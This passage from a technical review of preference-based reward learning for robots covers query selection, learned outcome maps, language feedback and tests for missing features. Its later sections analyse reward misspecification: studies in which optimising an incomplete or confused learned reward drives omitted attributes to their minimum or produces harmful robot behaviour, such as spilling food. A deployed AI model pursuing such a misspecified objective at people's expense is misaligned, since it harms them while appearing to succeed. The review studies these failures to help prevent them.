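| 8 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| 16 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| 32 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.52 |

Information gain was the most accurate rule in four dimensions and the least accurate in 16 and 32. This is surprising, because the rule is designed specifically to reduce uncertainty about the weights. It may be partly because the samples and the search for the best question become less reliable as the space grows. With a short list of outcomes, CMA-ES-IG is therefore somewhat less accurate than information gain, but it showed users better trajectories on average than the other two methods at every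 number of dimensions tested.

Fourteen people then taught a robot arm to hand them a marker, a cup and a spoon, and a small social robot to express happiness, sadness and anger. They ranked three trajectories at a time. They rated how well the robot adapted to them on a scale from 0 to 8, giving CMA-ES-IG 5.2 and information gain 4.5 (p = 0.009). For ease of use, CMA-ES-IG scored 5.5, information gain 5.1 and plain CMA-ES 4.9, and only the difference between CMA-ES-IG and plain CMA-ES was significant. When participants ranked the three methods, CMA-ES-IG came first on average and information gain last.

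The study measured how young university students experienced teaching the robot, since nobody knew their true preferences. The study is good evidence that visible progress matters to people who teach a robot for a short time, but not that the robot learned their preferences more accurately.

### Asking only about what affects behaviour

Choosing questions by information gain can also waste some on distinctions that don't affect which throw the robot should choose. Suppose a person answers questions about simulated throws at many speeds, but the physical arm can only throw at one speed. The accuracy-minded and speed-minded candidates then rank the arm's throws identically, by how far they miss. The question that tells the two candidates apart would still have an information gain of 0.72 bits.

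Ellis and colleagues replace uncertainty about the weights with a measure f(w, w′) of how similarly two reward models behave. It might compare how they rank the trajectories that the robot will actually have to choose between. Their rule asks the question with the highest value of

Σ E[P(q | Q, w) P(q | Q, w′) f(w, w′)] / E[P(q | Q, w)],

where the sum runs over the answers and the expectations over reward models drawn from the current belief. This is the similarity that two reward models would have, on average, if the learner drew them from its belief after hearing the answer.

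For the two candidates, let f be 1 if both draws are the same candidate and 0 if they differ. Before any question, two draws match with probability 0.5. The original question raises this probability to 0.53 on average, and the question with differences six times as large raises it to 0.91. If f instead compares how the candidates rank the arm's throws, and the arm has only one speed, f is 1 for every pair. Every question then scores 1, so the robot can stop asking.

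Under an earlier rule, maximum regret, the robot finds two plausible reward models whose best trajectories each score badly under the other model, and asks the person to choose between those trajectories. She sees behaviour that is ideal under at least one plausible reward model, which should also make progress easier to notice. But the robot must be able to find the best trajectory for any reward model. Ellis and colleagues see this as a practical obstacle, and their own rule avoids it because it requires only the similarity measure and samples from the belief.

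The new rules were tested in cases where the reward is learned in one setting and used in another. In one test, the system learned where to hold the spoon from questions about a simulated feeding arm, then had to apply the reward to a different model of arm. In another, it learned from questions about comments on an online forum for veterinary advice, then had to judge comments about philosophy. A simulated teacher answered the questions, choosing the better option about 95% of the time. The new rules beat information gain in both tests, and in a third with artificial data.

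Part of this advantage arose because the new rules had access to examples from the second setting and information gain did not. The tests show that telling the learner where the reward will be used helps. They are weaker evidence that information gain wastes many questions when the setting stays the same. Matching f to the final goal wasn't always best. On the forum comments, a version that compared predicted answers eventually did better than the ranking version, even on the ranking measure.

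### Deep networks without an outcome map

Sixty-eight answers are very few for a neural network that takes raw states as input. Zhou and Biyik say that learning a reward model means asking a person thousands of comparison questions, which they consider often impractical. Christiano and colleagues (2017) chose the questions for their deep-network method by training several reward models and asking about the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, call this a crude approximation of information gain and point out that Christiano and colleagues found it made the results worse in some tasks.

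Cercola and colleagues keep a probability distribution over only the last layer of the reward model, which has about 512 parameters in their language-model experiment. For each prompt, the method samples reward models from this distribution to find a response that looks best. It then pairs that response with a rival that is either strong or hard to predict, using a setting between 0 and 1 to balance the two criteria. After 1,400 comparisons, the reward model predicted 58% to 60% of new choices correctly, depending on the setting, compared with 56% when trained on random pairs and 50% for guessing.

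With 3,500 comparisons, the best setting reached 63.5% and random pairs reached 54.9%. These figures come from a single run, and random pairs did worse than with 1,400 comparisons, so chance may account for some of the gap. Both experiments used another reward model, trained on a large preference dataset, in place of human judges.

A deep-network method for robots also has to produce trajectories worth asking about because, like Daniel and colleagues' robot, it can get feedback only on outcomes it has already achieved. In *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a simulated arm therefore learns a model of how its actions affect its surroundings. The arm uses the model to predict the results of possible movements and carries out those that combine high predicted reward with high uncertainty. The method then selects pairs of completed movements for comparison by the same two criteria.

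On ten tasks, such as opening a door or using a hammer, the arm's success rate averaged 76% over a million time steps of training. It averaged 63% without either the uncertainty bonus or the special choice of questions, and 69% with the bonus alone, so choosing the questions accounted for about half of the improvement. When Nabail and colleagues instead chose questions by entropy alone, the success rate on the door-opening task was close to zero. A simulated teacher gave all the answers using the benchmark's own reward, so the experiment doesn't show whether people could have answered these questions reliably.

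## Where the outcomes come from

A deep network can learn a reward without an outcome map, but it may need thousands of answers from people. A map can make many of those answers unnecessary, but it must be made first. A designer can write it, an algorithm can learn it from recordings of the robot, or people can answer questions that help build it.

| Source of the map | Input | Procedure | Output | Main weakness |
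|---|---|---|---|---|
| A designer | Knowledge of the task | Write a formula for each quantity | A few named quantities | Leaves out what the designer didn't think of |
| Recorded behaviour | States and actions, no human answers | Train a network to predict or reconstruct the recording | Unnamed numbers, often many | Keeps what moves or varies, even if nobody cares about it |
| People | Answers about likeness, features or preference | Adjust the map until it agrees with the answers | A few numbers or regions, sometimes with names | Uses human answers that could have gone into comparisons |

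### Writing the map by hand

For a thrown ball, a programmer can write the map in two lines of code, without any human answers. The robot experiments of 2014 and 2018 used maps of this kind.

A designer can make the list of outcomes longer to avoid leaving something out, but more features may require more comparisons. *DAPPER* (2025) tested robot skills with two, four and six features, and skills with more features tended to need more comparisons.

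The right quantity can also matter more in one situation than in another. A person may want the robot to keep well away from a stove that is on but not care about one that is off. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) lets people teach this for one feature at a time. In its user study, participants answered 100 questions about distance to a person and another 100 about distance to a stove. People would still have to say how to weigh the two features against each other.

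### Learning the map from how the robot moves

In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2023) think that people probably judge outcomes, meaning what an action leads to, rather than single pairs of states and actions. The usual deep reward model scores each state-action pair separately and adds up the scores, so it has no explicit information about what the action does. The paper's method, REED, supplies this information.

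1. One network encodes the current state as a list of numbers, another encodes the action, and a third combines them into a joint code.
2. A simple layer predicts the code of the next state from the joint code. Because this layer can do little by itself, the joint code has to contain the information about what the action does.
3. Training brings the prediction close to the code of the state that actually followed. It uses every step the robot has executed, whether or not a person has judged it.
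4. A linear layer turns the joint code into a reward, which the method fits to comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model.
5. The robot practises with this reward, and its new trajectories go back into the earlier steps.

Only the comparisons in step 4 require people. If two motor commands lead to almost the same next state, their joint codes should be similar, so a person's answer about one also helps estimate the reward for the other.

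Metcalf and colleagues measured how much reward the robot earned during training, as a share of what it earned when trained on the true reward. For a simulated two-legged walker with 50 comparisons, the share was 0.21 with an existing method, PEBBLE, and 0.66 and 0.62 with two versions of REED. PEBBLE reached 0.74 with 500 comparisons. On a running task, 50 comparisons gave 0.35 with PEBBLE and 0.63 and 0.70 with REED, while 500 gave 0.86 with PEBBLE. Metcalf and colleagues describe this as a tenfold reduction in comparisons, though on these two tasks REED with 50 comparisons achieved most, but not all, of what PEBBLE achieved with 500.

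REED helped less when a simulated arm had to press a button. With 2,500 comparisons, one version of REED raised the share from 0.37 to 0.49, and with 10,000 it made no difference. The other version failed because it learned to give every state the same code, which makes the next code easy to predict but gives the reward model no information. Simulated teachers gave all the answers in these experiments.

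A code that predicts motion well can still be a poor guide to what people value. Suppose a bystander stood in the same place during every recorded throw. The arm's next position doesn't depend on how close it is to him, so encoding that distance wouldn't help the network predict it. Encoding a slight wobble in the elbow would help, because the wobble affects the next position, even though nobody minds it. The comparisons can still change the code, because the reward model shares parameters with the network, but 50 answers can't correct much. The method suits walking and running unusually well because a good walk depends largely on how the body moves.

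The same problem affects maps that compress a recording and try to reconstruct it. *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested such a map on a simulated arm whose trajectories each contained 2,037 numbers. The simulated person cared about four things, such as how upright the arm held a cup and how close it came to a laptop. The reconstruction map did much worse than the other methods, although it had been competitive in a small grid world with 19 numbers per trajectory. To reconstruct the arm's trajectory, a map must keep the positions and rotations of all the joints, which leaves less room for what the person cares about.

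### Building the map from the comparisons themselves

Ordinary comparisons can be used to learn the map from trajectories to outcomes as well as the reward. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2022) uses such comparisons to divide the possible states and actions into boxes. The outcome of a trajectory is the number of time steps it spends in each box, and the reward is a weighted sum of these numbers.

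Bewley and Lecue's algorithm first estimates a score for every trajectory that people have compared. It then splits the boxes where doing so best separates steps in high-scoring trajectories from steps in low-scoring ones, and removes splits that do too little to help it predict people's answers. In one maze task, nine boxes were enough.

Each experiment used 600 to 620 answers, which a person can give in about an hour. Robots trained on a simulated teacher's answers did as well, or nearly as well, as robots trained on the true reward in all four tasks. Robots trained on the pooled answers of 62 people nearly matched this in two tasks, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, but failed in the other two. In the maze, most of the recorded trajectories that reached the upper third continued to the food, so the answers didn't show whether people liked reaching the upper third or reaching the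 food. The algorithm made the entire upper third one rewarding box, so the robot got no extra reward for continuing to the food.

One participant later successfully taught the robot the maze by judging new trajectories while it was learning. She could rate the robot lower when it stopped short of the food, which people judging a fixed set of recordings could not do.

In every experiment with human answers, the algorithm split boxes only by the robot's state, never by its action. This gives some support to the idea that people judge what happens rather than the commands that cause it, though Bewley and Lecue are wary of generalising from it. It doesn't show that people look only at the end result, because the states included speeds and positions along the way.

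### Asking which behaviours are alike

Bobu and colleagues build the map with a different question: which two of these three trajectories are most similar? They reason that two trajectories will seem similar to a person if they agree on the features she cares about, even if the joints move quite differently. If she says that P₁ and P₂ are alike and N is the odd one out, the loss for that answer is

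max(d(P₁, P₂) − d(P₁, N) + α, 0) + max(d(P₂, P₁) − d(P₂, N) + α, 0),

where d is the squared distance between two outcomes and α is a margin. The loss is zero when N is further from both of the others than they are from each other, by at least α.

Of three throws from the earlier examples, A misses by 1 metre at 2 metres per second, B by 0.5 metres at 4 metres per second, and C by 1.5 metres at 2 metres per second. She says A and C are alike. With α = 1, the loss is zero for a map that returns both miss and speed, but 1.25 for a map that returns only the miss, which puts A as close to B as to C. Training therefore pushes the map to include speed.

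In the simulated arm task, each map had six outputs. Bobu and colleagues trained the similarity method's map on answers about similarity, and the other methods' maps on the same number of comparisons. With 100 answers, the similarity map was no better than the alternatives. With 1,000, it led to the most accurate predictions of new comparisons, averaged over 20 simulated people. An untrained network with random parameters often did better than the networks trained on comparisons. Bobu and colleagues suspect that the trained networks had learned features that merely happened to correlate with the training rewards.

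Ten people then each answered 100 similarity questions and made 100 comparisons about the arm. Only two features mattered, the distances to the table and to the laptop. The map learned from all 1,000 similarity answers predicted these features about twice as well as a random map (p < 0.0001). Reward models built on it also predicted people's remaining comparisons more accurately (p = 0.025), although the improvement was much smaller than in simulation.

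However, the random map used no similarity answers, so the user study doesn't show whether another 1,000 comparisons would have helped more. The researchers had also told participants which two features to consider, so a designer who knew those features could have written the map without asking anyone.

Some participants found it hard to weigh the two features against each other. If a trajectory matches a second one in height and a third in distance from the laptop, which of the two a participant judges more similar to it depends on which feature matters more to her. Answers to similarity questions may therefore reflect some of the preferences that the questions are meant to exclude.

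*Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses people's judgments of similarity to search for a varied collection of good solutions instead of a single best one. The search requires a measure of how different solutions are, so the algorithm learns to map each solution to two numbers, using answers to questions such as "is the second or the third solution more like the first?" It doesn't learn a reward, because the designer supplies the measure of quality.

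The ideal map for a simulated arm with ten joints returns the hand's position. The table shows a combined score for the quality and variety of everything the search found.

| How the algorithm obtained the map | Score |
|---|---|
| Written by hand | 74.8 |
| 1,000 similarity answers, collected in four rounds | 72.5 |
| 1,000 similarity answers, all collected at the start | 54.5 |
| Best map learned without answers | 53.0 |

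Asking all the questions at the start was hardly better than asking none, because the first solutions were random and mostly poor, and answers about them gave little information about the differences between good ones. In a maze task, the map learned from 200 such answers scored 42.0, compared with 40.0 for the best map learned without answers. A program that knew the true positions gave the answers in both tasks. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) also reports that a map learned from feedback agreed much better with human requirements than maps learned from data alone.

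### Letting people say what matters

*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* collects the reasons behind people's choices, which similarity questions leave implicit. In its main example, a person chooses between two mushrooms, says which one she prefers on each feature, and then describes in words which features decided her choice. The method assumes that any feature she doesn't mention was irrelevant to that choice, so it can swap the two mushrooms' values for that feature and treat the result as another comparison with the same answer.

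Suppose she prefers throw B to throw A and says that only the miss mattered. The method swaps the speeds and adds a comparison in which she prefers a throw that misses by 0.5 metres at 2 metres per second to one that misses by 1 metre at 4 metres per second. For a linear reward, the original answer only limits how much she can dislike speed relative to a miss, so the added comparison is needed to limit how much she can like speed. If there are six features and she mentions one, a single answer can yield up to 31 additional comparisons.

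In a study of 36 people, one group of 12 only compared pairs of mushrooms, another also judged each feature, and the third did both and added descriptions. Everyone answered 30 queries. The reward models learned fastest from the group that gave descriptions, especially when few features mattered. This feedback reduced the number of pairs needed but not the number of answers, because with six features, one query about a pair can contain seven choices and a description.

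The group that wrote descriptions did not report significantly more frustration than the comparison group or take significantly longer. The group that judged features without describing anything did take longer (p = 0.03). Those who wrote descriptions had to make the same judgements as well, so this result may be due to differences between the people in such small groups. The researchers also gave participants the reward functions to use, so participants never had to work out their own reasons. The method still needs a designer to list the features, and only helps find out which of them matter.

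The robot can also explain to people what to pay attention to. People teach a robot about some features better than others, so Merker and colleagues choose comparisons that focus on the features earlier teaching left unclear, and give an explanation with each question. In simulation, choosing questions this way was up to 30.8% better than standard active learning when there were few questions. In the user study, the choice of questions and the explanations each made the learned reward significantly more accurate, and each increased the other's effect.

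*Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the comparison with a remark such as "move farther from the stove". Before anyone uses the system, it learns from pairs of trajectories, each with a sentence describing how the two differ. Training maps each trajectory and sentence to a vector in a shared space, so that the vector from one trajectory to the other points in the same direction as the sentence's vector.

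The person then watches one trajectory and makes a remark. The method adds the remark's direction to the trajectory's position to get the position of an imaginary, improved trajectory. It assumes that she prefers this trajectory to the one she saw, and to those that would have resulted from other changes she could have asked for but didn't. A single remark therefore produces several comparisons.

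Ten people taught a robot arm to pick up a spoon without hitting a pan, giving 20 answers with this method and 20 with ordinary comparisons. Survey scores averaged 23.9% higher for remarks, and each answer took 11.3% less time, even though remarks had to be typed. People also rated the trajectories that resulted from remarks higher over the session (p < 0.05). However, eight of the ten found comparisons convenient, and only six found remarks convenient. In another study with ten people, choosing trajectories for their information gain didn't significantly improve these ratings over choosing them at random.

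The 20 remarks were enough because the researchers had done much of the work beforehand. They had collected 321 trajectories and prepared 496 sentences with the help of a language model. They matched the sentences to the trajectories using three hand-written features: the arm's speed, its distance from the pan and its success with the spoon. The people who taught the robot didn't have to build the map, but it still depended on what the designers had anticipated. Hirota and colleagues acknowledge that it is limited to feedback about objects seen in this earlier training.

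### Vision-language models as judges

Some recent work uses vision-language models, which process images and text together, to answer in place of people. This reduces the number of human answers needed but does not necessarily produce an outcome map. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri and Kawada (2026) have such a model rank images of a robot's behaviour, then fit a reward with the Plackett–Luce formula. They find the approach competitive. *VLP* (2025) trains a vision-language model to give preferences and reports better results than with rewards from general models. It checks the model's preferences against labels from a script, which tests whether they fit the task but not whether they match people's preferences.

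*RoboReward* (2026) reports that current vision-language models are far worse at rewarding robot tasks than at judging images or text. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) describes them as useful for coarse judgements but less reliable for rewarding every step, because their scores can change erratically from one moment to the next.

Hirota and colleagues came closer to testing a language-based map on people. They used one language model to vary the sentences and another to encode them, and real users judged the resulting behaviour. Those judgements show that the whole system was useful, but they don't measure how accurately the map would predict a person's rankings of new trajectories.

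### When a learned map saves answers

If a map takes M answers to build and saves s comparisons each time someone teaches a reward, the comparisons saved equal the answers used after M/s rewards. The saving depends heavily on what the learner would have used instead. At the earlier estimate of about 100 comparisons per dimension for a linear reward, a map that replaces twelve features with two saves about 1,000 comparisons per reward. If it took 1,000 similarity answers to build, it makes up for them with the first reward. A map that replaces four features with two saves only about 200 per reward, so it needs five rewards to make up for the same number of answers. If the designer could have written the same two features by hand, the map saves no comparisons and never makes up for the answers used to build it.

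This calculation ignores differences in how much effort each kind of answer takes. A similarity question requires watching three trajectories and conveys at most 1.6 bits, while a comparison requires watching two and conveys at most 1 bit. A remark requires watching only one. Time would be a fairer measure, but of these studies, only the one on remarks and the one on mushrooms report how long people took.

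Collecting many human answers for a map can be worthwhile if the answers are reused. Ding and colleagues also searched for varied images, using 10,000 similarity judgements from a model that other researchers had trained on about 20,000 sets of three images labelled by people. They used the same model for all 200 text prompts, so learning the map for each prompt required no new human answers. In a blind test, people preferred the resulting images 58% of the time and those from a simpler method 32% of the time.

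For robots, the best evidence that a map can be reused for a new person comes from Bobu and colleagues. They left out each participant in turn, built a map from the other nine people's similarity answers and used it to learn the left-out participant's reward. This map worked about as well as one that included that participant's answers, and significantly better than a random map (p = 0.043). A new person could therefore skip the 100 similarity questions. But all ten participants had heard the same description of the same two features, so the study doesn't show how well a map works for someone who cares about other features.

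## When the outcomes leave out something the person cares about

Suppose a person does judge throws by three outcomes, but the designer's map φ records only two of them, the miss distance and the speed. Her true weights are −2 for each metre of miss, −0.25 for each metre per second of speed, and −3 if the ball passes close to a bystander.

| | Miss | Speed | Close to the bystander? | Her score | Score without the third outcome |
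|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe throw | 0.2 m | 3 m/s | No | −1.15 | −1.15 |
| Risky throw | 0.1 m | 3 m/s | Yes | −3.95 | −0.95 |

She prefers the safe throw by 2.8, so under the Bradley–Terry model she would choose it 94% of the time. But a reward model with exactly the right weights on miss and speed scores the risky throw 0.2 higher, because it lands 10 centimetres closer to the target.

### An error that more comparisons can't remove

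The reward model's error has two parts. Estimation error comes from having a limited number of noisy answers, and it shrinks as the person gives more. Omission error arises because the map discards something she uses to choose. Suppose two throws have the same miss and speed, but one passes close to the bystander and she chooses the other 95% of the time. Any reward model that uses only the two recorded outcomes has to predict 50%, however many comparisons it is trained on.

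Her answers about close passes still affect the fit, because the model can fit them only through miss and speed. If close passes are unrelated to those outcomes, these answers look like random mistakes and mainly shrink the weights. For example, if one throw in five passes close, 32% of random pairs contain exactly one such throw. When the throws are otherwise nearly equal, the fitted weights are then about a quarter too small, at −1.5 for miss and −0.18 for speed. A metre of miss still correctly counts as much as 8 metres per second of speed.

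The error in the weights can be worse if the bystander stands near the target, because accurate throws then pass close to him more often. She rejects many of those throws, so the fitted penalty for missing is too small. That smaller penalty may improve the model's predictions while he stays there, but it will be wrong once he moves.

Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, prove an upper bound on the reward's error that divides the error in a similar way. Their learner can't observe the true state of the world, so it estimates the state with an imperfect model and calculates the trajectory features from these estimates. One term in the bound vanishes as the number of comparisons grows. Another depends on the accuracy of the world model, and more comparisons don't reduce it. The result concerns inaccurate features,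 not missing ones, and an upper bound can't prove that the second error persists. When an outcome is missing, the pair of throws with equal miss and speed shows that the error does persist.

A small map can still be the better choice when there are few comparisons. Suppose the alternative is a map with 12 outcomes, including the close pass and nine irrelevant quantities, and that exactly one of the two throws passes close in 1% of pairs. Leaving out the close pass then adds about 0.01 × 3² = 0.09 to the average squared error of the leads. The estimation error is roughly 4d/m for d outcomes and m comparisons, as in the earlier calculation for close calls.

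| Comparisons | Error with 2 outcomes | Error with 12 outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25 | 0.96 |
| 200 | 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 5,000 | 0.00 + 0.09 = 0.09 | 0.01 |

The larger map becomes more accurate after about 440 comparisons, which is more than most people would answer. The number would fall to about 44 if close passes affected 10% of pairs or, in the original case, if the designer knew which outcome was missing and added only that one.

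These averages don't show how unevenly the omission error is distributed. It is zero in 99% of pairs, but in the other 1% the lead is wrong by 3. Testing the model on new comparisons would hardly reveal the problem, because even getting every affected pair wrong would lower its accuracy by less than one percentage point.

### Why optimisation makes an omission worse

The robot chooses the throw with the highest predicted score rather than a random one, so it will choose a risky throw if the best path to the target leads past the bystander. A situation that affected 1% of the comparisons can then arise on every throw. Each time the robot chooses the risky throw over the safe one, it leaves the person 2.8 worse off for a predicted gain of 0.2.

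Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyse a general version of this problem. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but the robot's objective covers only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the robot can increase one attribute only by reducing another.

They prove that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its lowest possible value. As long as a missing attribute is above its minimum, the robot can reduce it and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that is in the objective. They also give conditions under which the person's utility eventually falls below any chosen level. At least one missing attribute must be able to fall far enough, and changing the world too much in any direction must lead to a state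 that is either impossible or bad for her.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The system's objective includes only ad revenue and engagement quality, leaving out diversity and also community well-being, which is extremely hard to measure. If no amount can fall below zero, the best state for the designers has 5 of each, a total of 20. The state that maximizes the system's objective has 7.07 each of ad revenue and engagement quality and none of the other two, a total of 14.1. The designers therefore end up worse off if the total started above 14.1. In the paper's simulation, utility rose at first, then levelled off and fell.

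These conditions don't hold for every robot. The theorem requires that the robot can always gain something by sacrificing a missing attribute. If the bystander stands behind the arm, throwing closer to him doesn't make the throw more accurate, so optimisation doesn't tend to endanger him. The harm in the throwing example also can't exceed 3 points per throw. And the theorem assumes that the robot keeps optimising as long as its objective can improve, while a designer can stop earlier. The theorem explains why an omission that hardly matters on random throws can matter a great deal after training, but it doesn't show that every omission is disastrous.

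Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is for the robot to keep all the missing attributes constant. Any gain in a suitably chosen objective is then a real gain for the person, but the robot has to avoid affecting things that nobody listed. The second is for the person to revise the objective regularly so that it covers the attributes that currently matter most to her. If the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough between revisions, improvement is guaranteed until too many attributes matter equally for the objective to cover them all. For the throwing arm, the second remedy would mean reviewing the list of outcomes before training and again as the throws change.

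Small errors in the learned reward can also produce a bad policy when the outcomes leave nothing out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which the learned reward attaches a little value to an intermediate step that is useful only for reaching the goal. The optimised policy stays at that step, because going on to the goal earns a large reward once but is followed by a long period elsewhere, which lowers the average reward.

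### Accurate predictions followed by bad behaviour

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) tested how well learned rewards work once they are optimised. In one simulated task, an arm with two joints had to reach a target. In the others, a robot had to feed a patient with a spoon or scratch an itch on a patient's arm. A program used the true reward to compare 52,326 pairs of trajectories, and a neural network learned a reward from these comparisons. The robot then trained on the learned reward.

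| Task | New comparisons predicted correctly | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the unsuccessful policy than for the successful one, so the optimisation had worked and the error was in the reward.

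In these tests, the reward model had all the information it needed, along with features irrelevant to the true reward. In the reaching task, these distractors included the angles and speeds of the joints. Fast rotation happened to be slightly more common in high-reward states, so the model gave it a small positive weight. The trained arm folded up and spun much faster than it had in the comparisons. The more distractors the researchers left in, the worse the arm performed, and removing all of them improved it drastically.

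Removing distractors didn't help with feeding, because the misleading feature was relevant. Almost all the recorded trajectories approached the patient's mouth from the front. The model learned that moving the spoon further in that direction was always good, so the robot moved it past the mouth and behind the patient's head. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes a similar confusion in a video game where the coin is always on the right, so a player trained to get it may learn to run right instead.

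To test the effect of an omission, Tien and colleagues withheld all information about the food from the reward model. The success rate in the feeding task fell from 97% to 4%. (The 97% is higher than the 60% in the table, apparently because this test used a larger network.) The robot still brought the spoon to the mouth, but it spilled the food. The reward model had put too much weight on the position of the spoon and on some joint movements unrelated to the true reward. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so the failure came from what the reward model had learned, not from the robot's own lack of information about the food.

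More comparisons helped only in some tasks. Increasing their number from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate from 6% to 60% in feeding, but only from 4% to 10% in reaching and from 0% to 1% in itch scratching. In a running task, the learned reward became roughly correct with more comparisons. The true reward there depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the model received as an input. The policy trained with the most comparisons still ran poorly, which Tien and colleagues attribute to the optimisation. Itch scratching improved greatly when they added one feature that recorded whether a scratch had occurred, even though this could already be computed from the model's inputs. Both results support the idea that a few well-chosen outcomes make a reward easier to learn.

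The trajectories in these comparisons came from a well-trained policy with varying numbers of random actions, so the program never ranked the spinning arm or the spoon behind the head. Daniel and colleagues and Pinsler and colleagues ask people about the robot's own recent behaviour, which would bring such mistakes to their attention. Tien and colleagues expect such questions to prevent some failures, but consider unobserved relevant features an open problem. In the bystander example, the person would reject the risky throws as soon as she saw them, but the reward model could only lower the score of every throw with a similar miss and speed, including the safe ones.

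### Longer lists bring false clues

A designer who worries about omissions can record more outcomes, but some irrelevant ones will get weights by chance. With 50 comparisons and the earlier approximation, the weight of an irrelevant outcome will typically be wrong by √(4/50), or about 0.28, if throws usually differ by about one unit on that outcome. This hardly affects predictions for ordinary throws. But if the robot can increase that quantity by 10 units, the model predicts a gain of 2.8 points, as much as the real difference between the safe and the risky throw. The spinning arm was an error of this kind. Unlike an omission, such an error can be corrected with more comparisons, provided that they include such extreme behaviour.

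Merker and colleagues address this by using a language model to identify features that are probably irrelevant and starting with the belief that their weights are close to zero. In simulation, this improved on standard active learning, and discarding what had been inferred from earlier demonstrations about poorly taught features improved it further. With both changes, the reward of the chosen trajectories was 13.0% higher than with the standard method after 5 questions and 11.3% higher after 10, averaged over 20 test conditions. The designer can therefore use a somewhat longer list. However, if the language model wrongly labeled the bystander as irrelevant, the person would have to give more answers to correct that belief.

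### Checking whether any reward explains the person

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, estimate how well the best available reward explains what a person does. For comparisons, their idea would change the Bradley–Terry formula to

P(B ≻ A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β w · (o_B − o_A))),

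where the list of weights w always has length 1 and β measures how closely her answers follow it. When β is zero, every answer is a coin toss. The learner keeps a joint belief about w and β. If β is low for every possible w, no reward in the model explains her answers well, and the robot can stop and ask for clarification.

In their example, a robot arm moves a cup, and the learner uses three features: efficiency, distance to the table and distance to a laptop. After a perfect demonstration of keeping the cup near the table, the learner found the right weights and a high β. A person's less precise demonstration of the same goal gave the right weights and a somewhat lower β. The researchers then simulated a perfect demonstration of keeping the cup away from a person's body, which none of the features measured. The learner spread its probability over all the weights and concentrated it on the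 lowest values of β.

Bobu and colleagues tested the method on demonstrations and physical corrections, and suggest that the principle would apply to other kinds of feedback. It would probably work less well for comparisons, because each answer gives so little information. In the formula above, β is the overall size of the weights in an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit. Leaving out the bystander made the weights about a quarter smaller in the earlier calculation, but careless answers would have the same effect. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mistake a missing feature for noise, especially when the model is flexible enough to explain most inputs in some way. They expect that the robot would then need much more input to establish that no single reward explains all of it.

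A newer method, from *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), looks for features that the person taught poorly. A feature that someone consistently controls varies little across her demonstrations. If the distance to a laptop varies a lot, she may not care about that distance, or she may have been too busy keeping the cup upright. The robot can't tell which is true from the demonstrations, so it says that it is uncertain about this feature and asks for new demonstrations that take the laptop into account.

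This helps when the designer has listed the right feature but the person's teaching neglected it. It can't find a feature that isn't on the list. The designer could start with a very long list, but the method considers every subset of features, and each added feature doubles the number of subsets. Merker and colleagues therefore use a language model to shorten the list first.

### Comparing throws with equal outcomes

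A designer can also test the outcome assumption more directly by showing the person pairs of throws with the same miss and speed and checking whether she still has a consistent preference.

A robot that chooses its questions for information gain would never run this test by itself. The calculation assumes the list of outcomes is complete, so every candidate reward predicts a 50:50 answer for such a pair, and the calculated information gain is zero.

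One answer isn't enough, since she has to choose one of the throws even if she is indifferent. Suppose the designer suspects that close passes matter and shows her ten different pairs, each with one close throw and one clear throw but equal misses and speeds. If she is indifferent and answers at random, she has about a 2% chance of choosing the same kind of throw at least nine times. If a close pass makes a throw worth 3 points less to her, she has about a 92% chance of choosing the clear throw at least nine times. The outcomes don't have to match exactly, because a difference of 1 centimetre in the miss changes the expected share of answers by only half a percentage point.

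If the designer has no particular suspicion, the test needs more answers. The designer can ask about 20 pairs twice each, with other questions in between and the positions of the two throws swapped the second time. An indifferent person who answers at random will choose the same throw both times in about 10 of the 20 pairs, and has only about a 2% chance of doing so in 15 or more. Swapping the positions keeps a habit of choosing the throw on the left from looking like a preference. The person may remember her first answers, though, which would make her seem more consistent than she is.

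The choice of pairs matters as much as their number. If only 1% of throws pass close to the bystander, 20 random pairs with equal outcomes will probably include no such throw. Pairs whose trajectories differ greatly but whose outcomes are equal are more likely to reveal a missing outcome. Comparing throws from before and after training can also help, because optimisation may have made the harmful cases common.

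This test distinguishes a missing outcome from careless mistakes and from a reward of the wrong shape, both of which also lower β. Neither produces a consistent preference between throws with equal outcomes. For example, if the learner assumes a linear penalty for speed but the person's dislike grows with its square, two throws at the same speed still receive the same penalty under either. However, the learner can't use the 40 answers to estimate the weights of the recorded outcomes, and 40 is a large share of the answers many people are willing to give.

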